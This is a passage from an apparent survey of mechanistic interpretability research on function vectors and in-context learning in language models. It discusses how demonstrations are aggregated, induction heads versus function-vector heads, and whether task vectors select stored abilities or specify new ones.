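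This is compatible with Nadaf's results, because his templates all call for a short open-ended answer and so differ less than the formats Opiełka and colleagues compared. Direction is also a poor guide to what a vector does. In Nadaf's data, the task explained about 40 to 58% of the variation in how well vectors transferred, and the cosine similarity between them added at most 1.1 percentage points. Two vectors can point in similar directions and still differ in the small component that sets the task.

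### What each reading can keep

The stored-program reading explains the capitals results well. Promoting a hundred words gives most of the vector's effect, and the model's stored facts about each country can account for the rest. Nadaf's results are also consistent with this reading, since most of the answers were readable before injection and the prompts already named the task. The reading also allows for the antonym vector, which can't be described as a list of likely answers, because the key to a stored program need not resemble the program's output.

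The general-computation reading has better support from the antonym task and the day and month tasks. In these, the same vector has to produce different answers for different queries, so a fixed push toward certain answers cannot work. We would expect this if the vector specifies a relation and later layers apply it. But the dependence on the query shows only that the vector triggers a computation, not that the model computes antonyms and calendar sequences in the same way.

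## How the vector is built from the examples

In the prompt "let → let, make → made, sing →", the first demonstration fits two rules, copying the word or putting it in the past tense, because the past tense of "let" is also "let". Only the second demonstration shows that the rule is the past tense. To answer "sang", a model has to give "make → made" more influence than "let → let".

Demonstrations that pair inputs with the wrong outputs should damage the vector if the general-computation reading is right, but should do little harm if the stored-program reading is right and other clues identify the task. Researchers have tested this by tracing how information travels from the demonstrations to the end of the prompt, where the function vector forms.

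### From separate examples to a single vector

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced these routes in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, giving a verb's past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. They blocked the route from one position to another by replacing what the second position receives from the first with activations from a prompt of random words.

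The first scheme tested was the simplest that could work. Each answer takes information from its own input, and the final separator (a tab in these prompts, an arrow in the examples above) takes information from all the answers and the query. The demonstrations do not affect one another. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations when only these routes are open, and when each demonstration can also pass information to the next.

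| Task | Full model | Separate examples, pooled at the end | With links from each example to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete → sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalise | 99% | 55% | 94% |
| Country → capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

Pooling separate examples nearly matches the full model's accuracy on copying and past tenses, but reaches less than half of it on capital cities. Links between neighbouring examples recover most of the loss. Larger models can still need these links. In Gemma-2 27B, pooling alone reached 80% on capital cities but only 34% on capitalisation. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

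The model therefore seems to work in two stages. In the lower half of the network, each demonstration takes in information from the ones before it. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads at the final separator combine the results. The function-vector heads mostly belong to this second stage.

Bakalova and colleagues then changed what the routes carried. When the final separator received answers from a different but correct list of capitals, the model stayed accurate, so the route doesn't need to carry particular words. When the separator received mismatched pairs such as "France → London" and "Canada → Beijing", the model failed, often by naming the wrong capital. Those pairs still consist of countries and capitals, so the route must carry more than the types of input and output.

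Mismatched pairs caused the model to fail on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, matching athletes to their sports, it kept over 90% of its accuracy. For some tasks, the model uses only the kinds of words in the demonstrations, while for others it needs the correct pairing. This difference may explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels did little harm. The links between demonstrations usually carry the less specific information about the kinds of words. On the capitals task, for example, disrupting these links lowered accuracy only when the replacement words were not countries or capitals.

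The same experiments count against the idea that the model finds the demonstration most similar to the query and adapts that demonstration's answer. If it did, the final separator should attend mostly to similar inputs. The researchers replaced the vectors that determine this attention with ones from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy barely changed on any of the five tasks. Earlier work had found signs of similarity matching in text classification, so models may work differently on tasks like judging sentiment.

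### A weighted sum of examples

Wang and colleagues, a group that includes two of the same researchers, measured how much each demonstration contributes to the function vector of a single prompt. They blocked the final token's attention to every demonstration except one and recorded the resulting vector, v₁ for the first demonstration, v₂ for the second, and so on. Then they looked for weights that would rebuild the vector of the full prompt:

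v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each weight depends on the demonstration's position and must be the same for every prompt in a batch. On Gemma-2 2B, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 to the originals, and the sum accounted for an average of at least 87.5% of the variation in the original vectors (R² ≥ 0.875).

The finding that fixed weights work across many prompts doesn't follow from the design of attention. An attention head always outputs a weighted average, but it calculates the weights from the whole prompt, so hiding some demonstrations can change all of them.

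Much of the fit must come from what all prompts for a task have in common, though, so the finding is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. As a control, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the demonstrations of other prompts for the same task, and they often still got a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.85 and an R² of 0.70 to 0.80. A second control, which scrambled the directions of the example vectors, brought both measures close to zero.

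The rebuilt vectors also work when injected into zero-shot prompts, recovering most of the original vector's accuracy. In a small check on Gemma-2 2B with 20 demonstrations, they kept 94% of that accuracy for capitals and 88% for a past-tense task with ambiguous examples. This additive pattern fits the theory that a task vector acts as one blended demonstration.

A good fit doesn't prove that the demonstrations contribute independently, because the fourth demonstration's representations still contain information from the first three even when those are hidden from the final token. Wang and colleagues therefore added a mask that stops demonstrations from attending to one another or to the query, but lets the final token attend to them all. The weighted sum also fits well under this mask, but with different weights.

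### An ambiguous prompt, step by step

In the prompt "let → let, make → made, set → set, swim → swam, put → put, sing →", three demonstrations fit both copying and the past tense, and two fit only the past tense. The words are just an illustration, but the weights below are those Wang and colleagues found for past-tense prompts with this arrangement.

| Demonstration | Weight with the mask | Weight without the mask |
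|---|---|---|
| let → let | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| make → made | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| set → set | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| swim → swam | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| put → put | 0.35 | −0.01 |

With the mask, "put → put" has the largest weight, although it doesn't show which rule applies. It comes last, and function-vector heads tend to favour recent demonstrations. Without the mask, information from earlier demonstrations can reach later ones before the heads read them. The weight of "put → put" then falls to about zero, and the two informative pairs' share of the total rises from 46% to 77%. The resulting vector leans towards the past tense, and the model can answer "sang".

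The attention weights show the same shift. In prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them informative, we can compare how much of the heads' attention to demonstrations went to the informative ones. With the mask, they received 32%, close to the 30% an equal split would give. Without it, they received 61%. Giving informative demonstrations more weight is roughly consistent with Bayesian task inference, since "let → let" is about equally likely under either rule and so does little to distinguish them.

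On ordinary tasks, which have nothing to disambiguate, communication between examples instead mainly reduces the bias towards recent ones and spreads attention more evenly.

Communication could improve the vector in two ways. It could direct attention to better demonstrations (routing), or it could change the information that the heads collect from them (content). To separate these, Wang and colleagues took the routing from a run with or without the mask, did the same for the content, and measured how well the resulting vector worked when injected. If F(r, c) is that accuracy, with 1 for an unmasked source and 0 for a masked one, the contribution of routing is

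φ = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

Suppose accuracy is 40% when routing and content both come from the masked run, 60% when only routing comes from the unmasked run, 45% when only content does, and 70% when both do. Unmasking the routing adds 20 points if the content is masked and 25 if it is unmasked, so routing contributes the average, 22.5 points. Content contributes the remaining 7.5 points of the 30-point gain.

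The researchers tested 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and arrangement. Routing contributed at least five points in 146 of them, and content contributed that much in 56. In all but three of those 56, routing did too. On ordinary tasks, neither routing nor content reached five points in 48 of 90 combinations.

Differences in method may explain why this result seems to conflict with the one for capitals, where closing the links between demonstrations halved the accuracy. Bakalova and colleagues measured the model's answer to the full prompt, while Wang and colleagues measured the vector's effect on a new one. Bakalova and colleagues also closed the links by substituting activations from random words, which may distort the model's output more than setting attention to zero does.

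Bakalova and colleagues had tested past tenses with an even harder mixture, in which seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous. The full model still got 95% right, but pooling separate examples gave only 56%, and most of the mistakes were copies of the query. One might expect the model to reinterpret "let → let" as a past tense once it has seen "make → made". To test this, they used a circuit that was 90% accurate and replaced what the final separator read from one type of demonstration:

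| Demonstrations replaced | Source of the replacements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Prompts with only ambiguous examples | 90% |
| Ambiguous | Prompts with only informative examples | 94% |
| Informative | Prompts with only ambiguous examples | 2% |
| Informative | Prompts with only informative examples | 46% |

Surprisingly, accuracy halves in the last row even though the replacements are correct past-tense pairs, taken from prompts without any ambiguous examples. The model must represent "make → made" differently when "let → let" is also in the prompt, and it relies on that representation to outweigh the misleading examples. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the changed representation helps because it makes informative demonstrations attract more attention.

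An exploratory experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the stored-program reading some support. The final token finds informative demonstrations by comparing its search vector with their keys. They replaced that search vector with one from prompts that did not show the task, such as "make → make" or "made → make" for past tenses. In many cases, attention and injection accuracy stayed within a few points of the original. They suggest that the model may be doing "pattern matching in a shared semantic manifold", in which demonstrations from roughly the right area of meaning are enough. A rough idea of the task may be enough to find the informative pairs, but the heads were still reading the original demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that it is enough to build the vector.

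### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used sparse autoencoders to break task vectors into smaller parts. These networks learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "an antonym comes next".

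Applied directly to a task vector, this method gave a cluttered result with many irrelevant features. The researchers therefore adjusted the feature weights, θ, to keep the vector effective while using as few features as possible:

loss = prediction error on zero-shot prompts + λ‖θ‖₁

The second term penalises the total size of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On Gemma-1 2B, this removed about 70% of the features while preserving or improving the vector's effect.

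Task-detection features activate when a prompt has just completed an instance of a task, as at "cold" in "hot → cold", and 97% of their activation falls on the answers in the demonstrations. Task-execution features activate just before an answer is due, and 90% of their activation falls on the arrows. The best layer for injecting features was layer 11 for detection and layer 12 for execution.

Detection features causally affect execution features. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the main detection feature for a task, the matching execution feature usually became much weaker. The effect was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and putting a verb in its "-ing" form. Some tasks also share features. The translation tasks, for example, use a general feature for translating out of English and another for the target language.

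This division fits the two-stage account, since Bakalova and colleagues also found that the final separator collects its information from the answers in the demonstrations. But the features look a lot like stored programs. The execution feature for antonyms also responds to "and" in ordinary text containing "hot and cold", so the demonstrations seem to activate something the model already uses elsewhere.

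The method is somewhat biased toward this conclusion, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations learns only features that occur in them, and so would describe even a newly constructed task in terms of familiar parts. The description is also incomplete, since circuits of 500 features and positions recovered on average about 60% of the model's performance, where 0% is its performance with the whole circuit removed.

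### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before the discovery of function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented evidence that such heads might drive in-context learning in general. If so, much of what looks like learning a task would be a form of copying.

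Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related, as function-vector heads typically ranked around the top 5 to 10% for induction.

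The researchers then replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy far more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy, but mainly because some of them also acted as function-vector heads. When the researchers left the top function-vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

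The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on tasks like these but select induction heads for how they attend to repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt limited this bias by selecting function-vector heads on different tasks from those used for testing.

Most of the disagreement with the earlier study arises because that study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. This is unsurprising because long texts repeat many names and phrases.

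The two kinds of head may still have a common origin. In seven models from the Pythia family, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Accuracy on few-shot tasks began to rise around when the induction heads appeared, so function-vector heads can't explain the early improvement.

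A head that stops doing induction is not unusual in itself. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in three models with about a billion weights, the set of heads doing induction changed considerably during training, and even dominant heads lost the pattern.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the stepping-stone idea directly in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a billion-weight model with little incentive to copy. They excluded from the training objective every token the model could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair of tokens, about 32% of the total. After 5,000 steps, this model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained one. Excluding the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference.

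The model whose training weakened induction still learned tasks in context. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When no demonstration had the same answer as the query, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered for these tasks. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem to be a necessary step, although weak induction may still help, since the training didn't eliminate it. With accuracy around 20%, it is also unclear whether the same would hold in more capable models.

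Induction and function vectors may be related more abstractly. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5". The proposed mechanism has the same structure as induction, but the heads pass on the function "+1" instead of a token. Nine heads each supply a different part of the function, and their combined output adds one to the answer.

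### Learning without a clear task vector

All these results concern large pretrained models, in which researchers can't easily control what the training text contained. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a third group with a first author named Yang, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In the main one, each prompt used a new list of coefficients, w, and the model had to predict

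y = w · x

from examples of x and y. To do this, it had to work out the coefficients, or something equivalent, from the prompt.

A task vector formed in a three-layer model. Injecting it gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, though the model did better with the actual examples. The result depended heavily on the prompt format. Clear vectors appeared when each output directly followed its input and the prompt began with a placeholder token. When a separate "maps to" token came between input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, the researchers found no sign of a task vector. They suggest that pretrained models use the arrow's meaning, which a model trained only on numbers never learns.

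The vectors were clearest in models with three to five layers, often at the point where further examples stopped improving the predictions. Eight-layer models still learned well from examples, but injecting a vector into them worked hardly better than chance, apparently because the information about the task was spread over several layers.

Yang and colleagues produced a strong vector by also training the model to answer correctly from an injected vector alone. Injection then worked almost as well as a full set of examples, as long as the vector was in a middle or late layer. These models also did as well as or better than ordinary ones on several kinds of unfamiliar prompt, such as one that switches rules partway through.

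A transformer can therefore learn a task from examples without compressing it into one vector that researchers can move to another prompt. When an injection fails, the model may still have represented the task in some other form.

### Why selecting a task also requires computation

For four of Bakalova and colleagues' five tasks, the mismatched pairs rule out a simple version of the stored-program reading, in which the model just recognizes a prompt's topic, such as countries and capitals, and retrieves the usual task. The model instead performs computation in the ordinary sense, using the relation within each pair and giving more weight to pairs that distinguish one task from another.

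However, that computation could produce a key for looking up a stored program. A search engine may also give informative words more weight than common ones, but it only returns documents that already exist. A wrong example such as "France → London" could damage such a key because it doesn't match the stored program for capitals, just as it would damage a newly extracted relation.

A theorem by Wang and colleagues makes this concrete. They consider a simplified transformer with one attention head that only has to decide between two tasks, A and B. It calculates its answer as

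output = φ(x, Σ aᵢ ψ(xᵢ, yᵢ))

Here x is the query, ψ turns each demonstration into a vector, aᵢ is the attention that the i-th demonstration receives, and φ applies the pooled vector to the query. Training penalises large example vectors and abrupt changes in φ. The researchers prove that in any optimal solution that beats chance, all informative demonstrations of a task produce the same vector, and ambiguous demonstrations receive less attention than informative ones in the same prompt.

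This model's function vector is a weighted sum of example vectors, and the model gives informative examples more weight, much as Gemma does. But it only chooses between two tasks it learned in training, so the way a vector forms can't show whether a language model is choosing among known tasks or specifying a new one. The theorem doesn't cover prompts that follow a third rule.

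## Whether the vector selects an old ability or specifies a new one

A model that labels a cheerful film review "positive" may have worked out the rule from the demonstrations in its prompt, or it may have recognised a task that appeared many times in its training text. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition, which is identifying a task from the prompt and applying what the model already learned about it in training, from task learning, which is acquiring a new mapping from inputs to outputs from the demonstrations. A function vector selects an old ability if it depends only on task recognition, and specifies a new one if it can carry the result of task learning.

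### Telling recognition from learning

A model that only recognises tasks needs to see what kinds of inputs and labels the prompt contains, but not which label goes with which input. Pan and colleagues express this as an equation:

p(y | x, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = p(y | x, inputs {xᵢ}, labels {yᵢ})

The left side is the model's probability of answering y to the query x when it sees the demonstrations as pairs. The right side is its probability of giving that answer when it has the same inputs and labels but no information about how they are paired. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels makes no difference.

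The researchers tested models from three families, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets. They compared ordinary prompts with two altered versions. One used random labels, so that only task recognition could help. The other replaced the labels with numbers such as 0 and 1 and left out any wording that named the task. Because models tend to associate 0 with "negative", the researchers randomly reassigned the numbers to classes for every prompt.

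With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of demonstrations increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model was about ten points above chance with eight demonstrations. With number labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. The largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with numbers as with the ordinary labels when given 16 demonstrations. The gains were smaller when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

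This helps to explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels did so little harm, since most of their experiments used 16 demonstrations and models with at most 13 billion weights. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that they compete during pretraining, and that models in which they competed more were worse at in-context learning.

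Pan and colleagues concede that a model in the number-label test could map 0 and 1 back onto concepts from its training, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition. As in the foo/bar experiments, only the labels may have been new to the model.

Some version of this problem affects every possible test. If researchers paired words at random, no model could extend the mapping to a new word, because there would be no rule. A rule that covers new inputs has to use a property the model can already detect, such as sentiment, position in the alphabet or numerical size. Experiments can therefore use new labels, a new combination of steps or a new amount of change, but they cannot make everything about the task new at once.

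### Recognition heads and learning heads

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialise in one ability or the other. Each label corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, the one that raises the label's score in the final layer. Together, the directions for "positive" and "negative" span a small subspace. The researchers scored each head's output, a, as follows:

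recognition score = ‖P a‖

learning score = average of a · (u_correct − u_wrong) / ‖P a‖

P keeps only the part of the output in the label subspace, and u is the direction for a label. The average runs over all the wrong labels. Suppose there are two labels, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A head that pushes 3 units towards each label has a recognition score of about 4.2 and a learning score of zero, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that pushes 1 unit towards the correct label and 1 unit away from the wrong one has a recognition score and a learning score of 1.4 each.

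On seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt, removing the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama 3 8B reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%. Without those learning heads, the model still usually answered with a valid label, such as "positive" or "negative", but often gave the wrong one.

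The researchers then summed each group's outputs and injected them into zero-shot prompts. The vector from the recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, while the one from the learning heads helped less. This favours the stored-program reading for classification, since a vector that mainly indicates which labels to use was enough. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no short list of possible answers, the learning heads produced the better vector.

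However, these learning heads may not learn anything from the prompt. They attend mostly to the query, whereas the recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations. A head that responds to "I like this movie" by pushing towards "positive" could be using knowledge from training. Removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy when the labels were arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1. That would happen if the heads detect the query's sentiment, which the model needs whatever the labels are called.

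### New labels and altered inputs

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested three explanations of in-context learning. A model might select a task it knows from training, run a general learning procedure on the demonstrations, or combine several known tasks into a new one.

To rule out plain selection, one study replaced the answers in three text-classification datasets with strings very unlikely to have served as labels in training. LLaMA 2 70B scored near chance with few demonstrations but above 80 out of 100 with more. On two of the datasets, it eventually matched its performance with ordinary labels.

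They then kept the answers unchanged and transformed the input texts by a fixed rule. A general learning procedure should handle both changes about equally well, because the demonstrations still contain the information needed to classify new texts. But the model scored at or below chance, even with as many demonstrations as fitted in its prompt. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same demonstrations scored about 50, compared with 41 for guessing.

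Li and colleagues conclude that the model combines known tasks. It first judges the sentiment as usual, then replaces "positive" with whatever string the demonstrations use. When the inputs are transformed, it can no longer do the first step. This explanation lies between the two readings, because the model combines old abilities in a new way. The test of the general procedure is less conclusive, though. Even the simple classifier beat guessing by only about nine points, so a good learner might also fail on material this hard.

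Gao and Gao's experiments with "foo" and "bar" show how the replacement step can work. If "bar" follows a complaint in one of the demonstrations, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the sentence's class, "complaint", into the residual stream at "bar", so that position holds both the label and the class it goes with. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers compare the query's class with the classes stored at the label positions and copy the labels that match.

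Gao and Gao tested this in prompts with six demonstrations by replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class and keeping the original label. In Qwen3-4B, this shifted the relative probability of the two labels about 18-fold on average, while a replacement from the same class shifted it by only about 8%. Most of the effect of changing the class passed through the vectors that later heads use to determine which labels to attend to, as the account predicts.

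The model gets this new mapping from the prompt, but it's not clear that any single vector specifies it. At the final arrow, two heads write a vector that represents the class of the query, and Gao and Gao consider it the same kind of object as a task or function vector. The link between "complaint" and "bar" stays at the label positions, so copying only the vector at the arrow into a zero-shot prompt would probably not transfer that link. A model can therefore learn something new from a prompt even if its function vectors only select old abilities.

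The same study tested labels that contradict their usual meaning, such as calling every animal "food" and every food "animal". The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, showed no clear preference between the demonstrated label and the ordinary one, while the 8-billion-weight model favoured the demonstrated label by nearly three to one. Across four sizes, this preference grew with the combined effect of a group of heads that suppress the ordinary meaning of the label words. Larger models in this family follow the prompt more closely when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

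### A model with a known number of stored tasks

Nobody can list every task in a large language model's training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, avoided this problem by training small two-layer transformers on sequences from exactly K Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. With ten states, each chain is a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. The researchers sampled the K tables once and kept them fixed throughout training.

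A model can predict such a sequence well in two ways. It can work out which of the K chains produced the sequence and use the table for that chain, which it must have stored in its weights. Or it can count how often each state has followed the current one. If the current state is A, and A has appeared 20 times and led to B 12 times, the model can give B a probability of about 60%. Identifying the chain requires a shorter sequence, but only counting works for a chain that was not in the training set.

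The method the transformer learned depended on K, the number of chains it was trained on. With fewer than about 94 chains, it learned to identify them and failed on new ones. With more, it first learned to count. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, it later switched to identifying the stored ones if training continued long enough. Above that number, the researchers expect it to keep counting indefinitely.

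The models that identify chains build a task vector, φ, in the following way:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, λ. An attention head in the second layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The feed-forward network after it, ψ, combines the average with the current state, sₙ, to predict the next state. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector from a chain A sequence with one from a chain B sequence, the model predicted according to chain B's table.

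During training, the vector's information about the chain's identity rose towards log₂ K bits, the amount needed to identify one of K equally likely chains (6 bits for 64 chains). Further tests suggested that the vector represents how likely each stored chain is, rather than how often one state follows another in the sequence. This is very close to what the stored-program reading predicts, especially in its Bayesian version.

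For new chains, the model used a different circuit, in which an attention head found earlier occurrences of the current state and collected the states that followed them. This is a statistical version of an induction head, and it doesn't need a vector that represents the whole task. So in these models, as apparently in the foo/bar experiments, the vector selected a known task, while another mechanism handled the new one.

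This division of labour is not inevitable. Gibson and colleagues also built a simplified network that could not look up earlier occurrences and had to put everything it learned from the sequence into φ. When φ had at least about 100 numbers, enough for the full ten-by-ten table, and the training set contained very many chains, the vector carried the transition frequencies themselves and the network predicted new chains almost as well as counting does. With few training chains, the network memorised them, even when φ had room for the whole table. The full transformer behaved similarly when the researchers forced its second attention layer to average over the whole sequence.

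A task vector can therefore be either an index to stored tasks or a description of a new one, depending on how many dimensions it has and how varied the training was. Large language models have residual streams with thousands of dimensions and are trained on very varied text, which might favour descriptions. But some tasks appear in that text far more often than others, whereas the Markov-chain experiments gave every stored chain the same chance of appearing.

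Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on linear functions, with a new list of coefficients in each prompt. They drew those lists from clusters, each centred on a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A vector that only identified the nearest cluster could account for some of the improvement over guessing. So even though the coefficients were new, the models that gave the clearest task vectors may have been partly selecting a familiar cluster rather than specifying a new function.

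### Zero-shot skill and the success of injection

Nadaf addressed the question indirectly in pretrained language models by comparing how well each model does a task without help and with an injected vector. Across 12 tasks, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect abilities the model already has rather than teaching it new ones.

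The conclusion may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Injection rarely made a model worse, so tasks that started with high accuracy also ended with high accuracy. If a vector added exactly 30 points to every task, tasks that started at 5%, 20% and 50% would end at 35%, 50% and 80%, and the correlation would be 1 whether the gain came from an old ability or a new one. Comparing zero-shot accuracy with the improvement from injection would be more informative.

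Both scores could also be higher on tasks that are easier, or whose answers are easier to produce as the next few tokens, with or without a vector. Differences between models suggest that existing knowledge matters. When the task was to name a word's category, such as "animal" for "dog", injecting the vector gave 90% accuracy on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and only 9% on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. But each model's vector came from that model, so the low score could also mean that the extraction worked less well on Llama.

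The choice of tasks is a more basic limitation. All 12 were ordinary operations, such as forming plurals or naming capitals, and the prompts named the task. None was an invented rule that the model could follow only after seeing demonstrations, so the experiment can't rule out that a vector could give the model a new ability.

### Adding a number that only the demonstrations reveal

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a family of tasks that differ only in the number to add, which took every whole value from 1 to 30. Given "5 → 22, 31 → 48, 12 →", the model has to work out that the rule is to add 17 and answer "29". The query "12" gives no hint of the rule, whereas a country's name already suggests its capital. With five demonstrations, Llama 3 8B Instruct was right 87% of the time.

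To find the heads that carry k, they built the vector for each k as a weighted sum of every head's average output, with trained weights between 0 and 1. A penalty on their total pushed most of the weights to zero. They trained the weights on 25 of the 30 values of k. For the other five, the resulting vectors gave the right answer to 87% of zero-shot prompts, compared with 92% when the prompts included actual demonstrations.

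The training left 33 heads with substantial weights. Adding up their outputs without the weights gave 85% accuracy, whereas the top 33 heads by Todd and colleagues' method gave 31% and the top ten gave 5%. Most of the 33 heads selected by the training carried information that was the same for every k, possibly about the format of the answer. Three heads carried nearly all the information about k itself. A vector that combined these three heads' outputs for a particular k with the other heads' averages over all values of k still gave 79% accuracy. In prompts with demonstrations, replacing the three heads' outputs with averages cut accuracy from 87% to 43%.

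In each of the three heads, six dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation between values of k. These dimensions encode k as waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps. A wave that repeats every ten steps has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so the shorter waves identify the last digit. The longer waves show roughly how large the number is. Language models seem to represent numbers similarly when they do ordinary addition.

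The vector for "add 17" is built from the same parts as the vectors for "add 7" and "add 16". A list of 30 unrelated programs would not need this shared code, so the vector looks more like a setting on a common procedure than the name of a separate one. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that task information lies in a low-dimensional subspace when tasks vary along a few underlying dimensions. They do not claim to have recovered the whole circuit.

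Hu and colleagues also found that the heads get most of their information about k from the answers in the demonstrations. In prompts with conflicting examples, such as one that adds 4 and another that adds 9, the signal from each answer matched the difference between that answer and its own input. This shows that the model computes a separate difference for each pair. If every example added 17, the model could also find k by subtracting the average input from the average answer, without matching answers to inputs. In prompts with consistent examples, the signals from different demonstrations also tended to vary in opposite directions, which suggests that later ones correct errors in earlier ones.

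Still, adding 17 is not a new ability. The procedure that chose the heads did not use the five held-out values, but the model's training data surely included additions with all of them. And each vector came from prompts that demonstrated its own value of k. The result counts against a separate stored program for each value of k, but a supporter of the stored-program reading could reply that addition is one program with an adjustable setting. The Bayesian account treats a continuous family of tasks the same way.

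*Function Induction and Task Generalization* tests a stranger rule, off-by-one addition, which is unlikely to have been common in training. With 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six heads with those from prompts with normal sums. The model went back to normal addition on every test prompt, as one would expect if these heads carry the change that the model makes to a familiar task. Removing the same heads also lowered accuracy on a simple letter cipher and on multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, so the model uses these heads for several unusual tasks.

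This adjustment mostly fails for addition in base 8, where 13 + 35 is 50 because the digits go up only to 7. The model needs to change the normal sum, here 48, only when a column adds up to 8 or more. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* found that after 32 demonstrations, the model got both digits right in 16 of 100 sums like this one and gave the normal answer in 68. When only the last digit needed to change, it was right in 14 of 100 and gave the normal answer in 83. The stored-program reading predicts this fallback to a familiar task, but the model may have failed because the rule has a condition rather than because the rule is unfamiliar.

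In Llama 2 7B, the heads that add one in these sums are in layers 29 to 31, while Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads are all before layer 20. The off-by-one result therefore shows that attention heads can carry an unusual operation, but not that the standard function vector contains it.

### When the vector and the model disagree

A 2026 experiment on Llama 3.2 3B shows that a function vector can revert to a familiar task when the model itself does not. The task was to name the month k months after a given one. With k = 3, the demonstrations might be "March → June" and "April → July", and the answer to "November" would be "February". The researchers used Todd and colleagues' method to make a vector for each k from 0 to 11, and did so separately for prompts that used all 12 months, nine months, or only a four- or six-month stretch. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so prompts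 from a short stretch repeated the same few months.

The vectors passed the usual checks. The model could do the task with the demonstrations present. Vectors computed from two separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Injecting the vectors raised accuracy even for the worst set, from an average of 8% to 26%.

But when the researchers looked at the individual answers, they found that most of the vectors from short stretches of the year made the model do a different task, naming a month next to the query whatever the value of k. For prompts where the vector replaces the demonstrations, the last column of the table shows the share of correct answers minus the share of answers that name a neighbouring month. It leaves out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, for which the correct answer is the query itself or one of its neighbours.

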